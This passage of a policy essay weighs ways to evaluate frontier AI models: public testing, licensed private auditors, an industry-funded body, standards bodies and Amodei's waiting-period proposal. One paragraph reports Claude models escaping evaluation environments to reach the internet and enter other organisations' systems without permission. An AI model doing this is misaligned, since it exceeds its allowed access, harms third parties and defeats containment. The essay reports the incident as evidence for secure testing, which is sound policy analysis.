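| Safety-critical grey-box or white-box evaluation | What the model can do once testers have removed its tendency to refuse | Public body directly involved |

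The last kind of test shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, but a tester with that much access becomes a target for thieves. The results may also be sensitive, and a wrong verdict could do great harm. The comparison of nine industries linked these conditions to greater public involvement, although it could not show that public audits worked better.

There are also few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework, points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing.

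Testing can itself be dangerous. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Private auditors and government laboratories would both need strong containment to run similar tests, but the government could build a few secure facilities instead of inspecting many private ones.

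The strongest objection is that governments may lack the staff. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction like the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for this work. Under the proposal the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI could finish only 10 evaluations a year and developers released 15 models, five would go out without a full government test. The FAA's work on the 737 MAX shows that a regulator with too few experts can depend on the manufacturer even when it keeps its formal authority.

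A government tester may not be neutral either. The US government wants early access to powerful models and wants American companies to lead the industry. If its tests stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether it was lenient with a company for political reasons.

Before handing a test over to private laboratories, an agency also needs evidence that they can run it. The agency could have a laboratory repeat its test on 20 model versions and require the same verdict on at least 19. A laboratory whose true rate of agreement with the agency is only 85 percent would still have about an 18 percent chance of passing. More comparisons would reduce that chance, but they could take a while to collect because there are so few frontier developers. The agency could collect them faster by including older models and deliberately weakened versions.

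### Licensing private auditors now

Supporters of licensing would let private auditors start before standards exist and let the standards develop from their work. The FRONTIER Act follows this approach by having verifiers propose their own methods. The nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for a voluntary version at the state level. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have set up third-party panels to certify AI models and applications, but failed to advance fully in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In June 2026 the bill's sponsor joined forces with the sponsor of another bill, AB 1405, to propose standards for independent assessments (MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026).

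The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows which tests work. Several auditors using different methods will find more problems than one committee, and a regulator that sees all their reports can turn the best methods into common requirements. Underwriters Laboratories tested products for about nine years before it published its first standard. Licensing also builds a workforce that will be needed anyway.

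UL's insurers, however, learned from frequent fires, and catastrophes caused by AI should be much rarer. Suppose a lax verifier approves five developers' models, and each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Over five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 percent. The verifier would therefore have a clean record more than three times out of four, despite its bad work. Near misses and failed tests would provide more evidence if verifiers had to report them in a form that others could compare.

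The small number of clients also threatens auditors' independence. If three verifiers split five equally large developers as evenly as possible, each would have one or two clients, and a verifier that lost one would lose half or all of its frontier business. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their sources of income, and a federal watchdog would report each year on whether the market was independent and competitive. But developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. Random assignment and pooled fees would address this more directly, and a regulator could introduce both without waiting for better tests.

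Some voluntary schemes, including Fathom's plan, give certified companies protection from some lawsuits. If the test is weak, a company gets this protection without making its product much safer, and injured people may find it harder to get compensation.

Auditors can already agree on many findings about governance and security, so licensing is easier to defend for those audits than for judgements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act makes one verifier responsible for both, though the verifier may subcontract specialised parts.

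### An industry-funded testing body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an industry-funded body should write and apply the tests. The developers have much of the expertise, and together they could pay salaries that a public agency could not match. A single body would also stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors. If they all paid into a common fund, no tester would depend on a particular client.

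The nuclear industry offers some support for this idea. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund to inspect their plants. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO worked partly because another serious accident anywhere could have ruined all the companies, so each had a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

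But INPO also had a public regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the company to solve its problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Without such a regulator, an AI testing body could also struggle to get a company to follow inconvenient advice.

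AI companies also compete with one another much more than electric utilities did. They might agree on tests that their current models pass, or on requirements that are expensive for smaller rivals. Smaller developers already worry about the second possibility, as their complaints about the federal framework show. Pooled funding protects a tester from pressure by any single client, but the companies could still pressure it together.

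A government could reduce these risks by approving the body's tests before they took effect and giving independent experts a majority on its board. American stockbrokers already work under a similar arrangement. FINRA, an organisation they fund, writes rules for them, but most of the rules need approval from a federal agency. The companies that signed the White House accord have so far promised only to meet and develop standards together, not to submit them for approval.

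### Standards only for settled matters

An interview study from Oxford proposes that formal standards bodies, such as ISO, should standardise only settled methods and leave frontier methods, which are still changing, to faster intermediaries.

This division makes sense because a committee can take years to write a standard. Some requirements should still be useful by then, such as naming the model version in an evaluation report, but a list of hacking tasks that only the best models can do may be out of date within months. An intermediary could replace the tasks several times a year without changing the reporting standard.

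Researchers outside the formal standards bodies have already written the STREAM and AEF-1 standards. The government institutes' guide to automated tests does not cover AI agents.

Interviews are a good way to find out where people who work on standards run into delays. They are weaker evidence that a new division of labour would work, because interviewees are giving opinions about an arrangement that few people have tried. Interviewees may also favour a role for the kind of organisation they work for.

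The main difficulty is that intermediaries are left to decide the most important questions, such as whether a model can help build a weapon, rather than details such as whether the report names the right version. They can update their tests quickly partly because they do not have to consult everyone affected, so a company that fails may ask why it should accept the verdict of an organisation that no legislature chose. Many intermediaries also depend on developers for access to models, and a developer might withdraw that access after a critical report.

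This proposal therefore needs a public authority to decide whose tests count for legal purposes. The authority could recognise one version of a test for a limited time, such as six months, and renew that recognition only if laboratories still got consistent results and the test had not become too easy for the best models. This would work well with public testing of dangerous capabilities, since the government laboratory could be one of the fast intermediaries.

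### Choosing a test too early

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, supports using outside audits before tests are perfect, but does not support approving every audit. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

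If a government writes a poor test into law before standards settle, companies will optimise for it. Suppose the official test of a model's hacking ability uses only small networks. Developers will spend their safety budgets on the behaviour the test measures, and a model that is dangerous on large networks will get a reassuring certificate. Auditors who have bought equipment and trained staff for the test will have a reason to oppose changing it.

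In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT warns that a badly built assessment system could overlook the most consequential ways that AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example of an audit requirement that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

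The FRONTIER Act would be open to the second criticism if it were the only law on AI audits. It counts only large harms from single incidents, so its definition would exclude the harm from a chatbot that gave 10,000 people bad medical advice in separate conversations, even if hundreds became seriously ill. A law on catastrophes can reasonably have a narrow scope, but a company that passed an audit under the Act should not be allowed to advertise its chatbot as generally safe.

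### Waiting too long

Waiting for mature standards has drawbacks too. Companies will keep releasing models in the meantime, auditors will have less experience on which to base the standards, and later tests may have no reliable early results for comparison.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) emphasised this danger. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led it with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes. They argued that early policy choices can shape a technology for a long time and that the opportunity to set up good governance may not last. They recommended more transparency, third-party assessment, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. These measures don't require an agreed pass mark. A researcher can report that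 a model gave dangerous instructions even if no one has agreed how often a model may do so.

Legislators can also make early mistakes easier to correct. According to DLA Piper, the main frontier-model provisions of the Great American AI Act would have expired after three years, which would have forced Congress to revisit them. However, Congress may let a useful law lapse through inaction. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers keep the material behind their assessments for at least five years. If researchers discovered a flaw in a test, they could then identify the verdicts it had affected, wherever the verifiers had recorded each run in enough detail.

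### Amodei's proposals and time for testing

In November 2026 Dario Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

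Evaluators inside a laboratory could see problems that an auditor who visits once or twice a year would miss. They could watch a model during training, compare the tests staff ran with the ones they reported, and learn about dangerous internal uses before a public release. But people who work beside a company's employees every day may come to share their assumptions, as FAA specialists may have come to share Boeing's. Rotating the evaluators and having a public body pay them would help reduce this risk.

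The waiting period would give outside auditors time to test a model, which better standards alone would not do. METR typically needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and a thorough investigation of dangerous capabilities may take much longer. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also give a second team time to repeat surprising results. It would not guarantee good tests, and developers could argue over whether a new model was "much stronger" than the last.

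A government needs more confidence in its evidence to block a training run than to delay one. If a flawed test wrongly triggers a 60-day wait, the developer loses two months, but an indefinite ban could destroy a valuable project. Immature tests can therefore justify a short delay for further investigation more easily than a permanent refusal. The government still needs the power to act quickly if the investigation finds an imminent danger.

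David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let an industry shape the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes rules that smaller rivals may find harder to afford, but such rules may also reduce real risks. Legislators could limit the leading company's advantage by applying the waiting period only to the most capable models and funding government tests with fees that rise with a company's revenue.
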